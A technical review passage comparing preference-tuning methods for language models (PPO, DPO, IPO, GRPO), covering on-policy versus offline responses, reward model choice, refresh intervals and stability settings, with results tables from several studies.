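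Reward model benchmarks can also miss errors that matter only after the policy learns to exploit them. *R-Align* (2026) compared two generative reward models (language models that write out a judgment) that had similar scores on three benchmarks. When the same Qwen3-8B policy was trained with each, reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on independent tests while the other collapsed. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes weighting a reward model's ranking mistakes by how much they would harm policy-gradient training. This weighted accuracy usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

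### Prompts

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* tested how much the choice of prompts matters for school mathematics by running PPO on up to 20,000 prompts from each of three sources: UltraFeedback, mathematics questions mined from several collections, and the training questions of GSM8K. Training on the GSM8K questions with a 70B reward model gave the best result, raising GSM8K accuracy from the SFT model's 46% to 62%. The best run on UltraFeedback's general prompts reached 58%, so better-matched prompts added about four points.

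PPO with the 13B UltraFeedback reward model did worse on either set of mathematics prompts than on UltraFeedback's own prompts, probably because the model scored responses to unfamiliar questions poorly and PPO then reinforced the wrong ones. The same change of prompts helped with another reward model, so the effect of the prompts clearly depended on the reward model. A verifier could have avoided the problem on GSM8K's training questions, which have known answers, but these runs used only reward models.

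For general use, the researchers added mined math and coding prompts to UltraFeedback's and kept the total at 60,908 prompts. The overall score fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points with all four reward models, and the GSM8K score changed by at most 1.5 points in either direction. UltraFeedback already covers many tasks, so the new prompts mostly replaced useful ones.

More prompts may not help much either. Hou and colleagues found that the policy improved mainly early in training. Additional prompts after that improved it little, even though the training reward kept rising. Sampling four responses per prompt instead of one helped more, but going from eight to sixteen added little.

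### How well the ranking holds up

The order of importance proposed in 2024 follows the steps the researchers took to build their best model. DPO on the best dataset raised the score from 56.8 to 61.0, PPO raised it to 62.2, and the 70B reward model to 62.8. The mixed prompts then lowered it to 62.4. The gains are hard to compare because they come from choosing the best of 14 datasets, the better of two algorithms and the best of four reward models. A factor with more options, or more extreme ones, will usually look more important.

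The choice of data appears to matter less when the comparison covers a narrower range of datasets. The three best training sets in the DPO comparison differ by 1.8 points, not much more than PPO's 1.2-point lead on UltraFeedback. The two versions of UltraFeedback differ by 0.7 points, the same as PPO's average lead. The algorithm would appear to matter more if the comparison included poor implementations. In Xu and colleagues' code experiments, tuning more than doubled PPO's score on introductory problems, so a study that included such implementations could easily rank the algorithm first.

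The reward model's place in the order has the weakest support. All four reward models in the 2024 study came from Tülu 2, like the policy, and the results of Malik and colleagues suggest that differences among well-matched reward models hardly affect PPO. When they included mismatched reward models with good benchmark scores, the trained policies scored between 54.5 and 60.7. The best of these PPO policies beat DPO trained on the same preference mix by only 0.4 points, so in that setting a poor choice of reward model lowered scores far more than a poor choice of algorithm. The choice between online algorithms can matter just as little. With the same 9B reward model and four responses per prompt, Hou and colleagues got an average of 52.3 from PPO and 52.0 from GRPO.

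The evidence that preference data matters is stronger. Across the five datasets that the 2024 study used with both algorithms, scores varied by 6.3 points with DPO and with PPO, and the datasets ranked in the same order. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained eight models with DPO on five public datasets, keeping all training settings fixed. A Llama 3.1 8B model that scored 50.1 after SFT scored between 50.2 and 54.0 after DPO, depending on the dataset. With UltraMix, a new selection from all five datasets, it scored 56.0. UltraMix beat the best original dataset on every model, by 1.1 to 2.5 points.

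Those gains are larger than PPO's average lead, though the benchmarks differ and the study did not test an online method. The gains may also be somewhat inflated, because Djuhera and colleagues revised UltraMix twice after seeing scores on the same benchmarks. The original datasets also differed greatly in size. Still, when both algorithms are well tuned, the choice of preference data probably matters more than the choice between DPO and PPO. The 2024 ranking does not cover model size or the choice among DPO-style losses, which later sweeps varied.

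The effects of preference data and the reward model are also harder to separate than a ranking implies. To build UltraMix, Djuhera and colleagues scored every pair with an independent reward model and kept only the pairs where its scores matched the existing label. In four of the five datasets, the scores conflicted with the label in 20% to 30% of pairs. When DPO is trained on data filtered this way, part of the data's apparent effect therefore comes from the reward model. In PPO, preference pairs affect the policy only through the reward model trained on them, so part of the reward model's apparent effect comes from the data.

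## Experiments that change only the source of the responses

In most of the studies so far, the PPO and DPO runs differed in both their loss and the source of their responses. A simpler experiment keeps the loss fixed and trains one policy on stored pairs of responses and another on pairs it generates during training. Three studies from February to May 2024 did this, and online training performed better in most of their settings. Later tests on newer models found exceptions, mainly where the starting model was weak.

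### A simulated judge in place of people

The most thorough of these studies came from Google DeepMind. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, trained their policies with identity preference optimization (IPO), a close relative of DPO. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(h_\theta(x,y_c) - h_\theta(x,y_r) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

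where $h_\theta$ is the same log-ratio as in the DPO loss. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios grows, whereas IPO has a target gap. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in these experiments, the target is 5, so a gap of 8 costs as much as a gap of 2. Tang and colleagues avoided PPO because it is unclear how to run it on stored responses, and because its value function would have complicated the comparison.

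The researchers used four datasets: OpenAI's summarization data, the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH, and Chatbot Arena. For each, they trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on the original preferences and used it to relabel every pair. They then treated this "golden" model's labels, instead of human judgments, as the ground truth.

The offline runs trained a policy with 770 million parameters directly on the relabelled pairs. The online runs first trained a proxy preference model of the same size on those pairs. The policy then generated two responses to each prompt, the proxy picked the better one, and the policy was trained on the resulting pair with the IPO loss. Both kinds of run therefore drew on the same golden labels, but the online runs did so through a proxy that reproduced them imperfectly.

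Tuning also mostly favoured offline training. Tang and colleagues tried three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and two training lengths (4,000 and 20,000 steps) for the offline runs, but used one setting and 4,000 steps for the online runs, though that setting came partly from earlier work that had tuned it extensively on summarization.

### KL divergence as a budget

Tang and colleagues plotted each checkpoint's win rate against its KL divergence from the SFT model, much as Rafailov and colleagues had plotted reward in their sentiment test. They considered a method better if it had a higher win rate at the same divergence, an approach they borrowed from work on over-optimization by Gao, Schulman and Hilton.

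To estimate the divergence, they sampled one response to each of 256 prompts. At every token, they compared the policy's whole next-token distribution with the SFT model's, then added up the results:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{i=1}^{256}\sum_{t} \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\cdot \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})\big]$$

The divergence is summed over tokens, so longer responses use more of the budget. At an average divergence of 0.1 per token, a 50-token summary contributes 5 and a 100-token summary contributes 10.

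The golden model judged each policy on 2,048 prompts against a fixed opponent, a policy trained online with the golden model as the labeller. With both methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Online training generally had a higher win rate at equal divergence, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The gap between the peaks was larger on summarization and helpfulness than on Chatbot Arena and harmlessness.

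Moving further from the SFT model therefore does not fully explain the online policies' advantage. Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal divergence but did not try to match compute, and the online runs also had to train a proxy and generate text. They used only the datasets' training prompts, so the results do not show how either method handles new prompts.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) attributes the gap to weak regularization in DPO-style losses, which do little to restrain a policy once it has moved far from the responses in the data. It proposes reweighting stored pairs to approximate the objective that fresh samples would give. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several similar methods, which give less weight to responses that the current policy is unlikely to generate.

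### Replaying the online run's own data

An online run trains on far more varied responses than a fixed dataset contains. To test whether this variety explains the gap, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run along with the proxy's labels, then trained a new policy on the saved data.

If the pairs stay in their original order, the new run should repeat the online run exactly, because it starts from the same model and makes the same updates. The two runs matched to within about 0.1% on measures such as the loss, although they drifted slightly further apart near the end. In earlier attempts, losing just one or two batches made the learning curves diverge drastically.

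The researchers then shuffled the pairs, keeping the same prompts, responses and labels. The results were little better than those of ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where the shuffled run came close to the online one. Light shuffling did no harm on any dataset, but heavier shuffling markedly lowered the win rate at a given divergence.

The shuffling comparison is the study's best-controlled result, because even the labels are identical. It suggests that the match between the data and the current policy matters. In a shuffled run, the policy may train early on responses that only a much later policy would write, and near the end on responses it stopped writing long ago. Light shuffling did little harm, which suggests that the responses need only be fairly recent. Lanchantin and colleagues studied this question by varying how often they refreshed the responses.

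### Which stored responses help most

Another possible explanation was that the stored responses were poor. Tang and colleagues built three new offline datasets from the same prompts, using responses from the SFT model and from an online run after 800 and 4,000 steps. The golden model labelled all of them.

| Sources of the two responses | Result of offline training |
|---|---|
| Original dataset | Among the best |
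| SFT model and 800-step policy | Among the best; whether it beat the original data depended on the task |
| 800-step and 4,000-step policies | Worse |
| 4,000-step policy for both | Only slightly better than the SFT model |

The 4,000-step policy wrote very good responses, but training on pairs of them hardly helped, even over 20,000 steps. A clear difference in quality within each pair was not enough either, since pairs with one response from the 800-step policy and one from the 4,000-step policy did poorly. In the datasets that worked, at least one response in each pair was close to what the SFT model would write. Offline training on such pairs resembles the first stage of online training, which also starts from the SFT model's own responses.

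The theory behind IPO predicts that the trained policy should improve on the policy that generated the data, but this assumes that the data cover every possible response. Responses from a single well-trained policy cover only a small fraction of the possible responses.

The original data did well partly because Tang and colleagues had trained the SFT model on both the chosen and the rejected responses from all four datasets, so the stored pairs were already close to the model's own output. Offline training could be at a greater disadvantage on a public dataset with responses from unrelated models.

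### Classifying responses is different from writing them

DPO and IPO train a policy to classify pairs. Given two responses, the policy in effect predicts that the one with the higher log-ratio $h_\theta$ is better. Online training may have performed better because the proxy classified pairs more accurately than the offline policy and so supplied better labels.

The proxy was more accurate than the offline policies, ranking about 70% to 90% of its training pairs correctly, while the policies peaked at around 70%. The comparison was not fully even, because the proxy takes both responses as input together and the policy scores each separately. The proxy also became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the original data, which may partly explain why online training eventually over-optimized.

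Classification accuracy did not predict the quality of a policy's responses. Online policies classified the stored pairs no better than chance but produced better responses than the offline policies, which classified 60% to 70% of the pairs correctly. Even among checkpoints from offline training, accuracy had little relation to win rate. These accuracies come from samples of 256 pairs and single training runs, so small differences mean little, but the accuracy gap between online and offline policies is too large to be sampling error.

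A policy can rank two responses correctly while being very unlikely to generate either of them. Tang and colleagues found that the chosen responses became less probable in every run, most sharply in the offline ones. Lambert showed the same drift with Olmo. Offline policies often reached high accuracy by making the chosen response less likely and the rejected response even less likely. In online training, the policy generates both responses in every pair, so each update directly changes the probabilities of its own responses.

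Lanchantin and colleagues likewise note that no theory guarantees how much a lower DPO loss will raise the expected reward. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), another survey, notes that in practice offline training may improve how a model ranks curated responses without fixing the errors that arise only when the model continues its own text. Developers therefore can't rely on accuracy on stored pairs to choose a checkpoint, and need to sample from the model and judge what it writes.

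Tang and colleagues used each policy to classify pairs of its own responses, and neither online nor offline policies did significantly better than chance. An optimal policy would classify such pairs almost perfectly if preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model, so all of the trained policies were probably far from optimal.

### A simpler loss and larger policies

IPO and DPO both lower the probability of the rejected response. To test whether this caused the gap between online and offline training, Tang and colleagues instead used SFT on the better response, which ignores the rejected one. Online training still did better on two of the three tasks they report. On the third, Chatbot Arena, offline training did about as well, or slightly better at high divergence.

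With this simpler loss, which only raises probabilities, the shuffled replay matched the online run, so the order of the data mattered for IPO but not for this loss. A plausible reason is that lowering the probability of a response the policy no longer generates accomplishes little, and the freed probability can go to any other response. The researchers did not test this explanation. The result narrows their broader conclusion about on-policy sampling, because variety in the data could explain the gap with the simpler loss.

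These tests do not include PPO. According to *Humanline* (2025), earlier work found that a version of PPO trained on static data performs similarly to offline DPO, and that online DPO closes much, but not all, of the gap between offline DPO and standard PPO. Both findings suggest that PPO's advantage comes more from the source of the responses than from its loss.

Tang and colleagues also trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, keeping the same proxy. The gap between online and ordinary offline training shrank slowly with size. The gap between online training and the shuffled replay shrank much faster on two of three tasks, so larger policies may be less sensitive to the order of their data. They conclude that larger policies alone would probably not remove the problem, but they could not tell whether the gap would level off. They also cut the batch size and the number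 of training steps for larger models to save compute, so model size was not the only thing that changed.

### When the best responses are far from the starting model

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) examines when fresh responses matter. It separates on-policy sampling from the "negative gradient", its term for an update that explicitly lowers the probability of some responses. PPO uses both, offline DPO uses only the negative gradient, and SFT on stored chosen responses uses neither.

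The first experiments used a toy problem in which a response is ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and the reward is known exactly. In one version, the starting policy rarely produced high-reward tokens. In the other, it produced them often. With the total number of samples fixed, drawing small batches from recent policies worked better than drawing large batches that became outdated as the policy changed. Outdated samples did much less harm when the starting policy often produced high-reward tokens.

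They then trained language models on three tasks where the true reward depended only on length. Training used a reward model fitted to preference pairs, as an ordinary online run would, rather than the true reward.

- In Min Length, shorter responses are always better, so the ideal response is one that the starting model almost never writes.
- In Mode Length, the best response is close to the dataset's average of 203 tokens, which the starting model already produces.
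- Skew Length has the same goal as Min Length, but 95% of the responses in the preference data are cut short, so the data look unlike the starting model's output.

PPO made each update on 64 responses, but the researchers varied how many it collected at a time, from 64 to 256. With 256, the last responses were three updates old when PPO used them. Fresher responses led to faster progress on Min Length and a bigger advantage on Skew Length, but made almost no difference on Mode Length. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, fresher responses also gave a Pythia-1.4B policy a higher reward with two simpler online methods.

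Only the comparison between offline and on-policy DPO keeps the loss fixed. The table shows the average final length (shorter is better), with its spread after the ± sign, and the training time until convergence on one GPU. Reward-weighted regression (RWR), an online method, trains on the policy's own responses and gives more weight to better ones, but it has no negative gradient.

| Method | Min Length, tokens | Time | Skew Length, tokens | Time |
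|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 1.3 h | 11.8 ± 14.0 | 0.12 h |
| On-policy DPO | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 0.4 h | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.4 h |
| PPO | 20.5 ± 25.4 | 4.84 h | 15.8 ± 11.1 | 7.26 h |
| On-policy RWR | 65.5 ± 36.7 | 15.5 h | 15.8 ± 9.3 | 15.5 h |

On Min Length, offline DPO reached the same length as on-policy DPO, only more slowly. On Skew Length, on-policy sampling led to a better final policy. PPO's average was worse than offline DPO's on both tasks, so comparing only those two methods would have suggested that online training didn't help. However, the spreads are wide, and a reward for writing almost nothing is far from what developers want, so on-policy DPO's advantage over PPO may not carry over to ordinary tasks.

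The negative gradient helped under similar conditions. Offline DPO clearly beat SFT on the chosen responses in Min Length and Skew Length, but not in Mode Length. It also beat SFT on AlpacaFarm and, with a Mistral-7B policy, on UltraFeedback. In that UltraFeedback run, the chosen responses became more likely during training, unlike in Tang and colleagues' experiments. Tajwar and colleagues suggest this is because UltraFeedback pairs responses from models of different ability, which are easier to tell apart than two samples from one model.

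Their theoretical explanation depends on the direction of the KL divergence between the policy $\pi$ and the optimal policy $\pi^*$. Supervised methods minimize a version of $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi^*\|\pi]$, which penalizes the policy for missing any good response, so the policy spreads probability over all of them. On-policy methods minimize $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\|\pi^*]$, which lets the policy concentrate quickly on a few good responses. DPO's negative gradient has a similar effect. This helps explain why PPO and DPO both beat supervised methods, but not why on-policy DPO beats offline DPO, since both concentrate probability.

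It is harder to establish how often real tasks resemble Min Length. Tajwar and colleagues think they usually do, because raters tend to prefer longer responses than models write before preference training. But Singhal and colleagues found only a modest preference for longer responses in the datasets they examined. The condition is more useful for interpreting results than for predicting them, since developers seldom know in advance where the best responses lie.

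### DPO with a language model labelling at every step

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, used human raters to compare models trained online and offline, whereas Tang and colleagues used a simulated judge. At each step of online DPO, the policy, based on Google's PaLM 2-XS, wrote two responses to each prompt. The much larger PaLM 2-L chose between them, judging each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first position. Offline DPO trained on the original datasets with their human labels. The study made the same comparison for IPO and for SLiC, another loss on preference pairs.

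| Task and loss | Online preferred | Tie | Offline preferred | Mean quality (1–5), online and offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 and 3.46 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 and 3.44 |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 and 3.57 |
| TL;DR, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 and 2.93 |
| TL;DR, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 and 3.23 |

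In every row except helpfulness, the percentages could have come from as few as 54 to 91 comparisons, but gaps this wide would be convincing even with samples that small. In a four-way test on TL;DR, raters preferred online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on human labels 6%, and reinforcement learning with one trained on AI labels 3%. The rest were ties. Online DPO's responses were longer, but raters also scored them higher than other methods' responses of similar length.

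However, the labeller changed along with the source of the responses, and online DPO lost its advantage when the labeller was weaker. On TL;DR, with Gemini Pro as the judge, online DPO beat offline DPO in 82.1% of comparisons with PaLM 2-L as the labeller. Its win rate fell to 46.7% with the smaller PaLM 2-S and to 35.8% with PaLM 2-XS, which is the same size as the policy. Human raters scored the version labelled by PaLM 2-XS about the same as offline DPO (3.41 against 3.46).

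Guo and colleagues also ran online DPO with a fixed reward model trained on PaLM 2-L's labels. This version won less than 30% of comparisons against online DPO labelled directly by PaLM 2-L, but it still beat ordinary reinforcement learning with the same reward model. The large advantage that human judges found therefore comes from fresh responses combined with a strong labeller, and the study can't show how much each contributed.

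The online runs also used many more labels. Their behaviour changed visibly after about 2,000 steps. By then, PaLM 2-L had labelled roughly 256,000 samples, nearly three times the number of pairs in the TL;DR training set that Huang and colleagues used. Offline DPO overfitted sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO kept improving. The human comparisons used the best checkpoint of each method, so this overfitting did not determine their outcome.

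In Tang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the online policy had no labels from a stronger model beyond those the offline policy trained on directly. Their result is therefore better evidence that fresh responses themselves help, even though a model's labels on new samples add no information about what people prefer. But a small T5 proxy may imitate a large T5 judge more easily than inconsistent human raters, which would make online training look better than it would in practice.

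### Mixed results on newer models

Small policies and simulated judges remain common in this kind of experiment. For example, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) used Pythia-2.8B policies and a gold reward model for its controlled comparison.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, ran a similar test on somewhat larger models. They trained three models with DPO on UltraFeedback prompts, using either the dataset's stored responses or each model's own. PairRM, a model that ranks responses, labelled both sets. Training took one or two rounds, and the scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

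| Responses, round 1 | Responses, round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B (SFT only) | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Stored | – | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | – | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Stored | Stored | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Stored | Own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

For Llama, the model's own responses worked better in every comparison, and training on them for two rounds gave the best result, 44.5%. For Zephyr, stored responses were much better in the first round, but the model's own responses were better afterward. Phi-2 hardly changed with either. Sun and colleagues propose that training has two stages, in which a weak model first needs varied responses to learn what people prefer, and a stronger one then benefits more from its own high-quality responses.

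The Zephyr result seems to conflict with Tajwar and colleagues' finding that fresh responses were most useful when the best responses were far from the starting model. The difference may be due to how often the policies sampled. Tajwar and colleagues' policies sampled continually, so they could approach distant responses in small steps. Zephyr had only one round to improve, and a model learns little from comparisons between its own responses if nearly all of them are poor. UltraFeedback's responses come from many models, including some much stronger than Zephyr. That variety may also explain why they helped here, while pairs from a single strong policy did not help in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

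Other recent work mostly favours on-policy data. *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual training, repeated its DPO pipeline on EuroLLM-9B with responses from a smaller model, aya-3B, and kept everything else fixed. The gains over the starting model were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero, whereas training on EuroLLM's own responses had improved 10 of 14 settings. *CroCo* attributes the difference to the source of the responses rather than their quality, because the effect appeared whichever model supplied the off-policy data. This explanation is plausible but not conclusive for EuroLLM, since responses from a 3-billion-parameter model may be less useful for training a model three times as large.

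*Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) found that online and mixed methods significantly outperformed purely offline ones on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It also notes that the quality and variety of a model's own responses often limit these methods, which fits what happened to Zephyr.

One of the few comparisons that gives both methods the same number of labels comes from outside language. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) used DPO to improve a model that predicts protein structures, and allowed online and offline runs the same number of calls to a scoring program. On one test protein, the two did about equally well with 100 calls. With 1,000 calls, online DPO scored 0.708 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 however many calls it was allowed. Each result is an average over five random seeds. If language models behave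 similarly, online sampling would bring little benefit to a developer who can collect only a few labels.

*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that on-policy pairs helped more on reasoning problems with a definite answer, while stored pairs mostly helped on more general tasks. Mixing the two consistently beat either source alone.

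## How often the responses must be refreshed for DPO to match online methods

Generating new responses at every update gives up much of the simplicity that made offline DPO popular. Semi-online DPO compromises by training the policy on responses from a slightly older copy of itself. Lanchantin and colleagues tested how old that copy can be. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same prompts and labeller throughout, varying the number of updates between refreshes, $s$, from one to infinity.

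### Mathematics: 100 updates between refreshes did no harm

The researchers took about 257,000 training problems with known answers from NuminaMath, a large collection of competition problems. A verifier checked each response and accepted equivalent forms of an answer, such as 2/4 and 1/2. DPO training excluded prompts whose sampled responses were all correct or all wrong. Such prompts provide no training signal for GRPO either.

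| Method | Updates between refreshes | MATH-500 | NuminaMath test | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO achieved 56% of online DPO's gain on MATH-500. The four runs with fresher responses finished within 1.7 points of each other, with standard errors of 1.1 to 1.3. The NuminaMath test set distinguishes the methods best because it is larger and its standard errors are about half a point. Offline DPO trailed the other four runs by 2.4 to 3.2 points on that set. The standard errors come from sampling 50 solutions to each problem and do not cover variation between training runs.

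Each update used 64 prompts, so with $s = 100$ the policy trained on 6,400 prompts between refreshes of its responses. Besides using fresher responses, the semi-online and online DPO runs updated the reference model at each refresh, while offline DPO kept the original one. They could therefore move further from the starting model at the same $\beta$, and the paper does not compare the runs at equal KL divergence.

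### Instruction following: a wider gap from 1,000 prompts

For open-ended instructions, the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A public reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses. Two GPT-4 models judged the results on length-controlled AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

| Method | Updates between refreshes | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
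|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

The column headings in the paper's main table are out of order, so the order here follows a later table that repeats some of the scores.

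Offline DPO was at an unusual disadvantage in this experiment because it had less data. Training used only 1,000 prompts, in batches of 32, for up to 1,500 updates, or 48 passes over the prompts. The online run generated new responses on every pass, so it could train on up to 48,000 different pairs, while the offline run reused the same 1,000. Choosing the best checkpoint avoided the worst of the offline run's overtraining but did not add data. The gap between the runs therefore reflects the benefits of both fresher responses and more of them.

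The mathematics results give a rough idea of how much the small set of instruction prompts mattered. With 257,000 mathematics problems, a run needs about 4,000 updates before it repeats one, and offline DPO still fell well short of online DPO. On instructions, it achieved a smaller share of online DPO's gain than on mathematics, between 24% and 46% depending on the benchmark and judge. The small prompt set therefore probably widened the gap without creating it. An offline run on 48,000 different WildChat prompts would have settled the question, and the full dataset of a million conversations is large enough to supply them.

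A model can also score well on these benchmarks while getting worse at other tasks, such as math. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online DPO model scored 62.8 on AlpacaEval, compared with 43.5 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on both kinds of prompt together avoided this loss, and the resulting model scored 65.6 on AlpacaEval and 57.3 on MATH-500.

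### Settings that kept online DPO stable

Online DPO often diverged suddenly, so its good results depended on settings that Lanchantin and colleagues found along the way.

On mathematics, responses became very short and validation scores fell if the reference model stayed fixed. Llama's shorter answers were more often correct at the start of training, so the chosen responses tended to be short and the policy learned to be brief regardless of correctness. When the researchers updated the reference model, lengths rose gradually instead. On open-ended instructions, the reward model scored long answers higher, which pushed lengths up. To offset this, the researchers divided the reward by response length when choosing a checkpoint.

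Another problem was falling entropy, which means that the policy concentrated its probability on fewer next tokens. On mathematics, entropy fell in every semi-online and online run, with either loss. It did not appear to fall in offline DPO, but that measurement used the stored responses, which the trained policy had not written. Adding an entropy bonus to the loss did not reliably fix the problem. Entropy fell less on open-ended instructions.

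The optimizer settings also affected stability. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size plus a small constant, epsilon. If epsilon is tiny, even a near-zero gradient produces a full-sized step, which may be mostly noise. Raising epsilon made DPO more stable, and the mathematics runs used $10^{-4}$, compared with $10^{-8}$ for instructions. If the researchers clipped the norm of the whole gradient at 1, as is usual, the higher epsilon would limit the root-mean-square step across eight billion parameters to about a ninth of the learning rate. Smaller steps keep an old copy of the policy similar to the current one for longer, which may partly explain why $s = 100$ worked on mathematics but was too unstable to use on instructions. On instructions, it would also have meant three passes over the prompts between refreshes.

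Adding an SFT term for the chosen responses, a common remedy when their probability falls, did not help. The probability of the chosen responses did not fall much in these runs, unlike in the offline runs that Tang and colleagues studied.

### Why GRPO and DPO updates look alike

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, argue that GRPO works much as DPO does, by contrasting good responses with bad ones. Suppose that a share $\hat p$ of the responses in a group are correct and that rewards are 1 or 0. The original GRPO gives each correct response an advantage of $(1-\hat p)/\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$ and each wrong one $-\hat p/\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$. Multiplying each advantage by the share of responses that receive it gives the same number twice, with opposite signs. Leaving out clipping and division by length, the update for one prompt is therefore

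$$\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}\;\big(\bar g_{+} - \bar g_{-}\big)$$

where $\bar g_{+}$ and $\bar g_{-}$ are the average gradients of the log-probability of the correct and the wrong responses. The DPO update for one pair is

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(g_c - g_r\big)$$

where $m$ is the margin and $g_c$ and $g_r$ are the same gradients for the chosen and the rejected response. Both updates make good responses more likely and bad ones less likely. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves the same relation for an agent's whole sequence of actions, again with binary rewards and no clipping.

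GRPO and DPO differ in their weights. GRPO's weight depends on how evenly the group splits. It is 0.5 when four of eight responses are correct, 0.33 when seven are, and zero when all are. As *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out, this weight is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. DPO's weight depends on how much more the policy already separates the pair than the reference model does.

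In Lanchantin and colleagues' online DPO runs on mathematics, even that difference largely disappears. With a refresh at every update, the reference model always equals the current policy, so the margin is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. DPO then takes the same kind of step as a policy-gradient method that samples one correct and one wrong response, so its similar performance to GRPO is unsurprising. The instruction-following runs kept the reference model fixed, which makes them a more independent test of the DPO loss. Results differed more in those runs, where online DPO led GRPO by 3.7 to 7.9 points in three columns and trailed it by 3.9 in the fourth.

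The similarity also weakens when rewards are not binary, because GRPO's update for a response depends on what else the policy sampled, while DPO's update for a pair does not. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) gives an example with four responses whose rewards are 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. If GRPO samples only the best two, their advantages are +1 and −1, and the second response becomes less likely. If it samples all four, the advantages of the same two are about +1.28 and +0.39, so the second response becomes more likely.

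Lanchantin and colleagues also tested whether DPO performs worse because it trains on only two responses per prompt. They paired every correct response with every wrong one and averaged the DPO loss over the pairs. Accuracy on mathematics hardly changed, and combining this loss with GRPO's made no substantial difference either.

### GRPO with two responses per prompt

If the contrast between responses is what matters, GRPO should work with only two responses per prompt. Wu and colleagues show that the errors from averaging the reward over so few responses even out over many updates. A correct response gets an advantage of 1 if its partner is wrong and 0 if its partner is also correct. For a prompt that the policy solves with probability $p$, a correct response's advantage therefore averages $1-p$, the same as in a large group if advantages aren't divided by the standard deviation.

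One experiment compared groups of 2 and 16 responses per problem on three mathematics models. Both versions trained on 512 responses per update and made ten passes over 7,500 problems, so the version with groups of 2 generated an eighth as many responses in total. It also used a learning rate eight times higher to make up for having fewer updates. It reached 98.1% of the average score achieved with groups of 16, in 21% of the training time.

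That percentage includes what the models could already do before training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to reason at length, averaged 33.3 on five benchmarks before training, 42.2 after training with groups of two and 43.8 after training with groups of 16. Groups of two therefore achieved 85% of the gain from groups of 16. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the same problems, groups of two did slightly better than groups of 16.

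Training with groups of two may work less well on hard problems, because two attempts rarely include a success. Wu and colleagues prove that small groups are no less likely to find a correct answer if the total number of attempts is the same and the policy does not get worse. In their main experiment, however, groups of two had far fewer total attempts, so the first condition was not met. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, the DeepSeek model solved 46.8% at least once in 32 tries after training with groups of two and 56.4% after training with groups of 16. That is a difference of about three problems, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed a smaller difference in favor of groups of two.

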